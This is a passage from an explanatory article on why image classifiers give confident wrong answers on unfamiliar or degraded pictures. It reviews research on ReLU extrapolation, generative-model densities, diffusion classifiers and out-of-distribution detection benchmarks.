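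Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost any input, multiplying all its values by a large enough number brings the confidence in some label as close to 100% as desired. This holds if the labels' logits all have different slopes in every region, meaning that no two of them respond to the pixels identically. The researchers consider it hardly imaginable that normal training would produce a network that breaks this condition, unless its output were constant.

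The proof starts from the fact that multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers moves it outwards along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave one of these regions and later return to it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit grows at its own steady rate. The gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit, and softmax turns a wide gap into near-certainty. Doubling the plate's logits had the same kind of effect.

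Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, although it is sometimes used to explain confident mistakes on real photographs. Pixel values have a maximum, usually written as 1, so a picture whose brightest pixel is at 0.5 can be made at most twice as bright.

The experimenters also tested whether the idea works within the permitted range of pixel values. They multiplied random noise until the network reached 99.9% confidence, which on CIFAR-10 took a median factor of 8.1. This pushed values out of range, so they brought them back in to make valid pictures. Confidence stayed above 95% in 99.9% of cases. At a factor of 8.1, nearly nine-tenths of the values would end up at the maximum, so the typical picture looks something like a badly overexposed photograph with scattered dark specks. The test proves that valid pictures with unreasonably high confidence exist,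 but it doesn't show that they are common in use, because the experimenters searched for the right factor for each one.

Darkening, the opposite operation, multiplies the pixel values by a number below one and moves the picture towards zero, a direction the theorem does not cover. An entirely black picture is all zeros, so multiplying it changes nothing, and it is one of the exceptions that "almost any" allows for. Many programs subtract an average brightness from each pixel before the network receives the picture, so black is no longer exactly zero, but darkening still moves the picture towards a fixed point a finite distance away.

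In a simplified network that adds no constants at any layer and receives raw pixel values, halving an image's brightness halves every logit. An image with logits of 6, 2 and 1 would have logits of 3, 1 and 0.5 at half brightness, and the network's confidence would drop from 97.6% to 82%. At a tenth of the original brightness, confidence would be 44%, and for a black frame it would be 33%, the minimum with three labels. Real networks do add constants, so this is only a guide to how they might respond to dark photographs.

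The theorem does not cover some common networks. MobileNet V2, the network in the Raspberry Pi tutorial, uses a version of the ReLU that caps its output at 6. Once every unit in its first layer has reached zero or the cap, making the picture brighter no longer changes the logits. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks based on the distance to stored training examples give nearly equal percentages far from all of those examples, even though these networks have no estimate of p(x) either. Confidence therefore grows far from the data because of the way ReLU networks continue linearly there, and a classifier can lack a prior over inputs without having this fault.

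### Why confidence often falls anyway

If a classifier learned nothing about which pictures are familiar, its confidence would separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones no better than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. Pearce and colleagues found published AUROCs ranging from 0.75 to 0.99. More elaborate methods designed for the task typically added only 0.01 to 0.05.

They argue that training turns the network into a filter for the details that distinguish its labels. An unfamiliar picture usually contains fewer of those details, or has them in odd combinations, so the network's features are smaller or form an unusual pattern. Smaller features produce smaller gaps between logits, which lowers confidence. This explanation fits most of their own experiments, though the evidence on feature size conflicts for larger data sets.

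Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found more broadly that networks' outputs tended to move towards one fixed answer as inputs became less like the training data. They trained networks on eight data sets and tested them on altered inputs, such as CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, or drawings for a network trained on ImageNet photographs. For a classifier, the fixed answer is close to the average distribution of labels in training, which is the best guess for someone who cannot see the picture. With 1,000 equally common labels, it would be 0.1% for each.

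The researchers traced this through the layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming features by weights that suit patterns in the training pictures. Unfamiliar features match these patterns less well, so the products are smaller, and they shrink again at the next layer. By the last layer the picture has little influence, and the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the digit and CIFAR-10 networks they examined, those constants alone produced something close to the average label distribution. They also proved that a version of this shrinking occurs in simplified ReLU networks. The proof assumes inputs of limited size, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about inputs that grow without limit.

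There were two exceptions. When the researchers deliberately altered digits to fool a network, the features became larger instead of smaller, and the outputs moved away from the average. The second exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the faces moved its output towards the average, as expected, but adding random specks moved it further away and raised the estimated ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A speckled picture can evidently contain too much of what a network looks for, and the same may be true of dark photographs, since they are often grainy.

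Kang and colleagues tested only pictures whose correct label was among the classifier's categories, so their results apply to the mug in the dark kitchen but not directly to the plate. For missing categories, Pearce and colleagues found that the main cause of failure was overlap, meaning that an unfamiliar picture produces much the same final features as some familiar one. Strange behaviour far from all the training data mattered less. On this view, the network mistakes a plate that resembles a toilet seat for one because the plate's features land among those of toilet seats. Estimating how probable those features are would not help much, since they would look normal. Pearce and colleagues also found that starting from a network with broader earlier training reduced the overlap.

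Networks trained on the same task also differ in how confident they are about unfamiliar pictures. Dupont tested the digit network on 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it was more than 99% confident on 63.4% of them. The full set of percentages implies an average confidence of at least 85%. Hein and colleagues also trained a network on MNIST and tested it on the same collection of clothing, and its average confidence was 65%. They used weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights that they say reduces overconfidence. This may explain part of the difference, though the networks differed in other ways.

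The argument applies equally to both networks. Its account of the loss and softmax is correct, and it explains why nothing guarantees a low score for the chicken. The score could be 10% or 99.9% depending on the network and the picture, and it has to be measured.

An ordinary classifier names a category even when its output has moved all the way to the average, because some label still scores slightly higher than the rest. Kang and colleagues instead had a network predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that falls back on its average prediction will decline. As they added more noise to the pictures, this network declined more often, while the standard classifier kept naming categories.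 The method uses no model of p(x), so a network can decline without a prior over inputs. But it depends on the output moving towards the average, and the specks on the faces show that this is not certain.

### When training discards the evidence

The crop-disease app that mistook a keyboard for a damaged crop may also have lacked the information needed to tell that the keyboard wasn't a crop. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that training on one narrow kind of picture removes the information needed to recognise other kinds. If every training picture shows a leaf, the fact that a picture shows a leaf doesn't help distinguish between diseases, so a network that keeps only the information useful for that task will discard that fact.

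They prove this under idealised conditions. The features that identify the domain (leaves, say, or X-rays) must be statistically independent of those that identify the category, and training must compress the picture perfectly, keeping only what is needed to identify the category. The network's features then contain no information about the domain. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and the researchers accept that real training compresses only partly. The result still adds to the second step of the argument, because training may discard the information a later check would use, as well as leaving the answer for a keyboard unchecked.

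The theorem has little relevance to a general ImageNet-1k classifier, because Yang and colleagues regard ImageNet as so varied that almost no features are common to all its pictures. They study specialised classifiers made by retraining a general one, which is how many apps get theirs.

They tested retrained networks on eleven narrow collections, including leaf diseases, food and satellite photographs. Excluding a collection of rocks that gave odd results, confidence had an average FPR95 of 38.9% on pictures from entirely different domains. A network for slides of colon tissue accepted 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of pictures of textures, but only 3% of chest X-rays. It accepted an average of 53% across eight such collections, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the figure for digits.

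The network clearly kept some of the information. Replacing confidence with a measure of how far a picture's features lie from the training features cut the colon network's 53% to 12.5% without changing the network, so its features must have retained a good deal of evidence that the confidence score did not use. The researchers did not measure the lost information directly, and they acknowledge that poor detection can also come from using the remaining information poorly.

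Their remedy is to keep a second, general network that has not been retrained. They used DINOv2, which was trained on a broad range of pictures, and measured how close each new picture's features were to those of the training pictures. They set the limit so that 99% of the training pictures passed. Pictures that passed then went to an ordinary detector based on the specialised network. For one such combination, the share of pictures wrongly accepted from other domains fell to 2.5%. The method resembles the gate that Warden proposed for the crop app, but it doesn't need to be trained on keyboards and other non-plants.

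Retraining DINOv2 on the narrow collections did not work nearly as well. With a threshold on its confidence, the retrained model accepted 43% of pictures from other domains. The unretrained DINOv2, used alone, accepted under 1% of them, but it also accepted almost 80% of pictures from the right domain that belonged to an unlisted category. In the crop app, such a filter should reject the keyboard but would probably accept a leaf with a disease that the app has no label for.

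## Whether a learned model of images supplies the missing prior

The fourth step of the argument was that a system with a good estimate of p(x) could recognise an unfamiliar picture and decline to classify it. The obvious way to build such a system is to train a second network, a generative model, to estimate p(x), and to reject any picture with a low estimate. Some generative models predict each pixel from the pixels before it and multiply the resulting probabilities. Others, called flows, convert the picture into a list of numbers that should follow a bell curve, then multiply the probability of that list by a factor for how much the conversion stretches the space around the picture.

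The result is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of volume, just as population density is people per square kilometre. The idea of refusing to classify low-density pictures dates back at least to 1994, but for a long time nobody could train a model of photographs good enough to try it.

### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested learned models of images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories include dogs, horses and trucks, and compared the probability densities it gave to new CIFAR-10 photographs and to pictures of house numbers from SVHN. They did the same with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

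The table gives their results in bits per dimension. This is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of values in the picture, so a lower figure means a higher density.

| Training set | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar pictures. The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture. A typical picture of a house number therefore had about 10⁹⁹⁴ times the density of a typical photograph of the kind the model was trained on.

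The same result appeared in two other kinds of generative model and at every stage of training, and averaging five separately trained Glows barely changed it. Models trained on celebrities' faces or on ImageNet also gave house numbers the higher density. But a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher density.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) reports that the density from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 pictures from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.083, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Rejecting pictures with high densities instead would catch the house numbers but let random noise through, because the model correctly gave noise a very low density.

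### Plain pictures get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that the two collections have roughly the same average pixel values but the house numbers vary less. A model that gives high density to the middle of its training data would then favour the house numbers. In support, they found that moving pixel values towards mid-grey raised the density for both collections. They also derived the explanation mathematically for a restricted version of Glow, using an approximation they describe as crude.

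Serrà and colleagues proposed that the density a model assigns to a picture depends on how simple the picture is. They tested a Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, on pictures from a dozen collections. Pictures of a single flat colour had the highest densities, followed by three collections with mostly empty black backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. They then averaged the pixels of the noise pictures in larger and larger blocks, until each picture was one flat colour, and the density rose as the blocks grew. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between density and the size of the compressed image file was stronger than −0.9. File size alone would have detected unfamiliar pictures about as well as the model.

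A more recent experiment favours simplicity over variance as the explanation. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added invisibly faint noise to the house numbers. Their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. (The paper gives the noise's variance as 0.0064, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of a pixel's 256 levels.) Yet Glow now gave the house numbers lower densities than CIFAR-10 photographs. Variance can't explain that reversal, but simplicity could, because faint noise makes a smooth picture much harder to compress.

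Lu and colleagues found the same preference in newer models, including a diffusion model, which generates pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They then took the cluttered CIFAR-10 training picture that the fully trained models had rated least probable, and trained new models on it alone. The new Glow still ranked the test pictures from plain to cluttered, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original. For iGPT, which predicts pixels one after another, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.96. A third model, PixelCNN++, did not keep the ranking and instead gave higher probabilities to pictures that resembled its single training example.

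These densities evidently depend only partly on which pictures were in the training set. An untrained iGPT showed no such preference, so the preference comes from training, but training on almost anything seems to produce it. Lu and colleagues say that nobody has yet explained why.

### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà and colleagues corrected for the effect by subtraction. Minus the base-2 logarithm of a density is the number of bits an ideal code based on the model would need to store the picture. They subtracted the number of bits that an ordinary lossless image compressor needs:

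score = bits needed under the model − bits needed by the compressor

A higher score means a less familiar picture. The Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues needed about 0.6 bits per value to encode a picture of one flat colour. A compressor needs almost none, so the picture would score about +0.6. A familiar photograph should take fewer bits under the model than under the compressor, so its score should be negative. The table shows how the correction changed the AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10.

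| Unfamiliar pictures | Glow, density alone | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density alone | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 (other categories) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

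The correction works very well on house numbers and flat colours. It works much less well on the ordinary photographs in the last two rows, where one of the four figures got worse. A plate on a kitchen table is much more like those photographs than like a house number. Lu and colleagues also found that the order of pictures within CIFAR-10 still ran from plain to cluttered after a similar correction based on JPEG file sizes. A correction can separate two collections better without making the density a good guide to what a picture shows.

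*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) describes a similar correction for diffusion models, whose densities also depend heavily on image complexity. The resulting detector performed about as well as the best detectors based on generative models at the time.

### The most probable picture never turns up

Even a perfect model can give its highest density to a picture that nobody will ever take. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but the actual result will almost certainly be a mixture with about 600 heads. Each such mixture is less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that their combined probability is much higher.

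The same thing happens with pictures, because they have thousands of values. Suppose each of 3,072 values is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every value is 0, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times higher than at a typical draw. But the region around that point has so little volume that practically every draw lands at a distance of 53 to 58 from it, close to the square root of 3,072, which is about 55. If 0 stands for mid-grey, the picture with the highest density is a plain grey square, but practically every picture drawn is speckled.

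Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed checking whether a picture's density is close to the usual value for familiar pictures. Their test rejects unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, and it caught unfamiliar collections in several cases where a plain density check had failed. But as Serrà and colleagues point out, the test needs a batch of pictures of the same kind, while a phone app usually has to decide about a single photograph.

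A two-sided check also fails when most pictures from both collections have densities in the same range, because no choice of cut-offs can separate them. This may be true of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which PixelCNN++ separated with an AUROC of 0.526.

### Density depends on how the file stores the picture

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, object in principle to thresholding a density. A population density measured in people per square centimetre of map changes with the map projection, even though the people are in the same places. Probability densities also change when a file stores the same picture differently.

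For example, suppose the brightness of a pixel is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a file stores the square root of the brightness, which is roughly what many image formats do, it spreads out the dark values and squeezes the bright ones together. A dark pixel with a brightness of 0.01 then has a probability density of 0.2, and a bright one at 0.81 has a density of 1.8. If the file stores the square of the brightness instead, the densities are 50 and 0.62. Neither file loses information, but the dark pixel has the lower density in the first and the higher density in the second.

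Le Lan and Dinh prove that for practically any ranking of pictures, there is a reversible way of storing them that makes their densities follow that ranking. They also show that it is possible to swap the densities of a familiar and an unfamiliar picture without changing the overall distribution.

Nobody stores photographs in such contrived ways, so the proof doesn't explain why Glow gives house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 might well give house numbers a density of practically zero, since the collection contains none, and the fault would then lie in poor estimation. Le Lan and Dinh mention a concurrent paper that reaches that conclusion by assuming that familiar and unfamiliar pictures never overlap. They doubt this assumption because even the slightest random noise gives every possible picture some density in both collections. The single-picture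 experiment suggests that estimation is at least part of the problem, because plain pictures still had a high density when the training set contained none.

They recommend dividing one density by another. Changing how the picture is stored multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Meinke and Hein's two-source formula compares densities this way, as does the compressor correction, which treats the compressor as a model of pictures in general. Somebody still has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what the unfamiliar pictures will be like.

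### What this means for dark and blurred pictures

Darkness and blur both remove detail, so a density check may give a spoiled photograph a higher probability than a good one. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found that blurring a picture raised its density under a diffusion model. When they searched for the pictures with the highest densities, they got blank images, blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training photographs included no cartoons. Ordinary sampling from the model never produced such pictures, which is expected if the most probable pictures are not typical ones. On a collection of faces, the density had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the picture.

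An entirely black frame is one flat colour, so a check that rejects only low densities would presumably pass it. The two-sided check should reject it for its unusually high density. A moderately blurred photograph is harder to catch, because blur may raise a cluttered scene's density from unusually low to normal.

Grain lowers the density that a learned model assigns to an image. Even invisible noise lowered the density of the house-number images below that of CIFAR-10, and a photograph taken in a dark kitchen often has visible random specks. The same photograph could therefore look improbable in its raw form and probable after the phone's software smooths the specks away. Neither density would show whether a mug in the kitchen is still recognisable.

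Larger pictures have the same problem. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) describe a more recent way of estimating densities in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, and they report that the estimates do not depend on which particular images the model trained on. But *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a model trained on ImageNet pictures at 64 by 64 pixels that still assigns the highest probability to images of single objects on plain backgrounds and the lowest to images full of dense texture.

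### The density hidden in an ordinary classifier

A classifier's own logits also provide something like a density, without a second network. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, start by treating the exponential of each logit as the probability of a picture and a label occurring together, up to a constant:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Here z_y is the logit that the network gives label y for picture x, and Z is a single unknown constant that makes the probabilities of all possible pairs add up to one. Adding up over the labels gives the density of the picture alone:

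p(x) = [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)] / Z

so log p(x) = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)] − log Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so this reading is consistent with the percentages the classifier already displays. Apart from log Z, which is the same for every picture, log p(x) is the logarithm in Liu and colleagues' energy score.

The plate's two sets of logits gave identical percentages, but their logarithms were about 6.0 and 1.0. If these are read as densities, the first picture is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the second. In principle, then, an ordinary classifier could represent the missing prior in the common level of its logits.

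However, ordinary training doesn't put an accurate prior in the logits. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the softmax percentages, so adding 5 to all the logits for one training picture and subtracting 20 from all those for another would leave the loss unchanged. Two networks can therefore give every label the same percentage while implying very different densities, even for the pictures they trained on.

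Liu and colleagues argue that training nevertheless tends to raise the logarithm of the sum of exponentials for familiar pictures. A training step raises the right label's logit and lowers the others by the same total amount. When the right label is already well ahead, as in a picture with logits of 6, 2 and 1, its logit accounts for nearly all of the sum, so the sum grows. If the network is confidently wrong about a training picture, the same step shrinks the sum. The energy score is therefore plausibly useful, but it is a by-product of training the classifier and not an estimate of p(x).

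Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network called JEM to make the densities accurate too. Z involves a sum over every possible picture, so nobody can calculate it directly. So they had the network generate pictures during training, and adjusted it to raise the density of real photographs relative to the generated ones. JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against 93.6% for the same design trained only to classify, though its training was less stable.

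The table compares densities with confidence as detector scores. All of the networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Density, Glow | Density, JEM | Confidence, JEM | Confidence, ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Celebrities' faces | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
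| Interpolated CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

JEM's densities detected unfamiliar pictures much better than Glow's, and they correctly tended to be lower for house numbers than for familiar pictures. But JEM's confidence was a better detector than its density on all four collections. The confidence of an ordinary classifier, which is not trained on p(x), also beat JEM's density on three of the four. These results weaken the claim that classifiers fail to recognise when a picture is unfamiliar because they lack p(x).

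Learning p(x) did improve the confidence percentages, although this isn't the benefit we would expect from the argument. On CIFAR-100, JEM was almost perfectly calibrated, while the same design without this training was badly overconfident. However, JEM was two points less accurate (72.2% against 74.2%).

Liu and colleagues improved detection by retraining a classifier so that its energy score separated CIFAR-10 photographs from a large collection of other web images. This cut the average FPR95 from 33% to about 3%. The retraining provides a background for comparison, which JEM's densities lack.

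*Density-Softmax* (2023) estimates a density for the features that a classifier computes, instead of for the pixels. It scales this density to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies every logit by it, which never changes the top label. If the plate's features had a scaled density of 0.1, the classifier's confidence would drop to 44%. The method can help only if the plate's features look unusual, but Pearce and colleagues found that the worst failures came from unfamiliar pictures whose features looked normal.

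### Classifiers built from diffusion models

A generative model can also classify pictures itself. Some diffusion models take a label as well as a noisy picture, and researchers can turn one into a classifier without a softmax layer. The classifier adds random noise to the photograph, has the model predict that noise once for each label, and measures each prediction's error. It repeats this with different noise and chooses the label with the lowest average error. If the label "mug" helps the model remove noise from a photograph more than "laptop" does, the photograph is probably of a mug.

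Whether generative classifiers cope better with unusual pictures depends on the test. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares them with ordinary classifiers on five collections in which the test data differ from the training data. On celebrity faces and online comments (for which the researchers used text models), generative classifiers did better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones with similar accuracy on familiar data. The same may be true of tissue slides, but those results were noisy. The comparison is fairer because the researchers trained and chose the models without using any knowledge of how the test data would differ.

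*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) reports results on five altered versions of ImageNet. Generative classifiers beat ordinary ResNet-family networks on ImageNet-A, the collection of difficult photographs. On the other four, a classifier based on an autoregressive model had no noticeable advantage. A diffusion classifier beat all but one of the ordinary classifiers compared on sketches, but the autoregressive classifier and a flow-based one, which are also generative, did not do as well. The paper therefore attributes the diffusion classifier's success on sketches to its training to remove noise. If that is right, the success was not due to having a model of p(x).

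The amount of computation is a serious obstacle. *BiGain* (2026) notes that it grows in proportion to the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and 100 noisy copies for each, the program would run a large network 100,000 times to classify one photograph, whereas MobileNet runs once. Programs usually reduce this work by dropping unlikely labels early. If the program tried 10 copies for every label, kept the best 50 labels and tried another 90 copies for each of those, it would need 14,500 runs. *Noise Matters* (2025) measures the time for ImageNet in hours on 32 data-centre graphics processors. Its method, which learns a suitable noise pattern from a few examples, was more accurate than averaging over five random patterns and took about a quarter of the time, but it is still far from practical on a Raspberry Pi.

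A diffusion classifier also picks from a fixed list of labels. It compares the errors for those labels, so p(x) cancels as it does in Bayes' rule, and the plate still gets whichever label fits least badly. The program could refuse pictures with a high error under every label, but that would amount to a density check, with the usual bias towards plain pictures.

### What a realistic model would have to be

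The classifier lacks a model of which pictures occur, but the usual ways of adding one leave much of the problem unsolved. The missing prior can explain the failures only if "realistic" means more than an accurate probability density over pixels.

When a classifier has no category for what a picture shows, one can estimate how likely the picture is among the training photographs and how likely it is among the pictures people actually take. Comparing the two estimates helps only if both depend on what the picture shows, however plain it is. A compressor is a poor substitute for the second estimate because it doesn't reflect what people keep in their kitchens.

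For a degraded picture, a classifier's confidence should depend on how probable the picture is under each label, not on its overall probability, p(x). People take plenty of black photographs by accident, so a realistic model of phone pictures would rightly give a black frame a fairly high p(x). But the frame is about equally probable whether the lens was pointing at a mug, a laptop or a toilet seat, so Bayes' rule gives each label only its class prior, which is a third if the three are equally common. If the mug's outline is still visible, the picture is much more probable under "mug", and the percentage for that label should stay high. The model therefore has to cover how each listed object looks in bad light as well as good. A classifier trained on enough labelled dark photographs could learn the same percentages without estimating p(x).

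## Tests with objects that are not on the label list

The thousand ImageNet-1k labels do not include verdigris (the green film on old copper) or the photosphere (the visible surface of the sun). Hendrycks and colleagues ran a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on photographs of both. It labelled the verdigris a jigsaw puzzle and the photosphere a jellyfish, each with 99% confidence.

Researchers built ImageNet-O by selecting 2,000 photographs that fooled a ResNet-50. They started from a larger collection with about 22,000 categories, removed the categories on the ImageNet-1k list, kept the pictures that the ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence, and picked out the clear ones by hand. ImageNet-O shows that a sharp, ordinary photograph can produce a confident wrong answer, but it can't show how often that happens, because its pictures were selected for fooling the network. A DenseNet-121,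 which had no part in the selection, also did poorly, separating ImageNet-O from familiar pictures hardly better than chance.

### How often the confidence is high

Measuring how often classifiers fail on unlisted objects requires pictures chosen without regard to the classifiers' answers. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) assembled 31,807 such pictures from 637 unlisted categories for *ImageNet-OOD*. They removed every category that contains a listed one or belongs to one. They also removed all living things, because the official hierarchy of animals and plants is inconsistent. They then spent 20 hours choosing categories that a person can tell apart from the listed ones, and another six hours removing mislabelled pictures.

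In one example, a ResNet-50 gave a close-up of an ostrich 98% confidence. It was less confident about 95.3% of the unlisted pictures, so about 4.7%, or one in 21, got more than 98%. If 900 of 1,000 phone pictures showed unlisted things and the same rate applied, about 42 of them would get a wrong label with more than 98% confidence. The rate on a phone could well be different, because the unlisted test pictures came from web searches and include no animals or plants.

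A program can also accept a wrong answer given with much lower confidence. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that a ResNet-50 and a more accurate network both needed a confidence threshold of 38% to accept 95% of familiar pictures. An unlisted object labelled with 40% confidence would pass, and it counts towards the false-positive rate (FPR95) as much as one labelled with 99%.

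### Rules for refusing a picture

Two simple rules use only the logits. One sets a minimum for the confidence, the other for the logarithm in the energy score.

Another kind of rule ignores the logits and compares the picture's features with those of the training pictures. The nearest-neighbour version stores the training features and refuses a picture if even its closest matches are too far away. The Mahalanobis version stores only the average features for each label and calculates a distance to each average:

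d_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here f is the picture's list of features, μ_c is the average feature list for label c, and Σ measures how much the features of training pictures vary around their label's average. The detector rejects the picture if the smallest of these distances is too large.

Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar pictures vary a lot. Suppose two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. A picture that differs from the average by 3 in only the first feature has a distance of 3²/3² = 1, while one that differs by 3 in only the second has a distance of 3²/1² = 9.

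Yang and colleagues compared these rules on 13 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives average AUROCs for two collections of unlisted objects. OpenImage-O comes from a different source than ImageNet, so its pictures may also differ in style.

| Detector score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 |
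| Distance to nearest class average (Mahalanobis) | 0.760 | 0.648 |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 0.760 | 0.593 |

The distance rules measure whether a picture's features are usual for the training set, so they roughly substitute for the missing prior. If the lack of such a check were the main reason for the failures, these rules should easily outperform confidence, but they did much worse on these networks.

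Checks on the features do better on networks with broader earlier training. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that their best combination was a Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer, a newer network design, first trained on about 21,000 categories. They found no substantial difference in the benefit between categories that were in the earlier training and categories that were not, which suggests that the advantage did not come from having seen the "unknown" objects before. The same distance was often worse than confidence on other networks. A check on the features can therefore help, provided the features keep familiar and unfamiliar objects apart, as Pearce and colleagues' finding about overlap suggests.

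The distance rules can also fail on very simple pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the detectors on simple artificial pictures, including plain black, white and grey ones like those a covered or broken camera might produce. With a network called ConvNeXt, the confidence rule rejected all of them, while the Mahalanobis rule accepted all of them. The Mahalanobis rule did not have this problem with the vision transformer. Anyone installing a distance detector should first test it on a black frame.

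### Objects that resemble listed ones

An average over many unlisted objects hides large differences between them. The table gives the FPR95 of Bitterwolf and colleagues' best detector for five kinds of unlisted object:

| Unlisted object | Listed label it resembles | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Doughnut | Bagel | 84% |
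| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

Many people would confuse a fur seal with a sea lion, but few would mistake a doughnut for a bagel. A network with the longer label list correctly labelled 92% of the fur seals, so even they can be distinguished in the photographs.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) found such lookalikes in ImageNet itself. A recent project had rechecked all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet-1k validation set, which researchers use for testing, and could not match 2,597 of them to any label. Two trained annotators examined each of these using reverse image search, a description by the chatbot model GPT-5.4, and pictures of the most similar listed objects. A third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators found a listed object in 962 photographs and could not decide about 980. The remaining 655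 show something identifiable that is not on the list, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

The next table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 and for EVA02-L, a much larger and newer network, on several image collections. For each entry, the researchers tried 21 detectors and reported the best result, so the figures overstate how well a detector chosen in advance would perform.

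| Unfamiliar pictures | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 31.4% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 44.9% | 5.8% |
| NINCO, the 64 kinds of object tested by Bitterwolf and colleagues | 59.4% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 64.1% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 80.2% | 65.0% |

Progress on most unlisted objects has been large, at least for people who can run a network of this size. EVA02-L has 305 million parameters, about 120 times as many as the popular small MobileNet. On the lookalikes it still accepts nearly two-thirds. The individual rules compare as follows on the 655 photographs, where pure guessing would accept 95%:

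| Detector score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 85.8% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 70.8% | 67.2% |
| Distance to nearest training pictures | 91.5% | 81.4% | 75.3% |
| Distance to nearest class average (Mahalanobis++) | 82.3% | 70.7% | 65.0% |

Mahalanobis++ scales each picture's features to the same length before measuring the distance. It is the best of the four rules on all three networks, but the results depend more on the network than on the rule.

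These photographs aren't a fair sample of unlisted objects either, because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already accepted a wrong label for each one. The training photographs went through the same process, so they probably contain similar mistakes. A network may therefore have been trained to label a Denison barb as an electric ray, in which case a confident answer would be consistent with its training.

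Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that with specialised classifiers, an unfamiliar thing is not always easier to detect the less it resembles anything familiar. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

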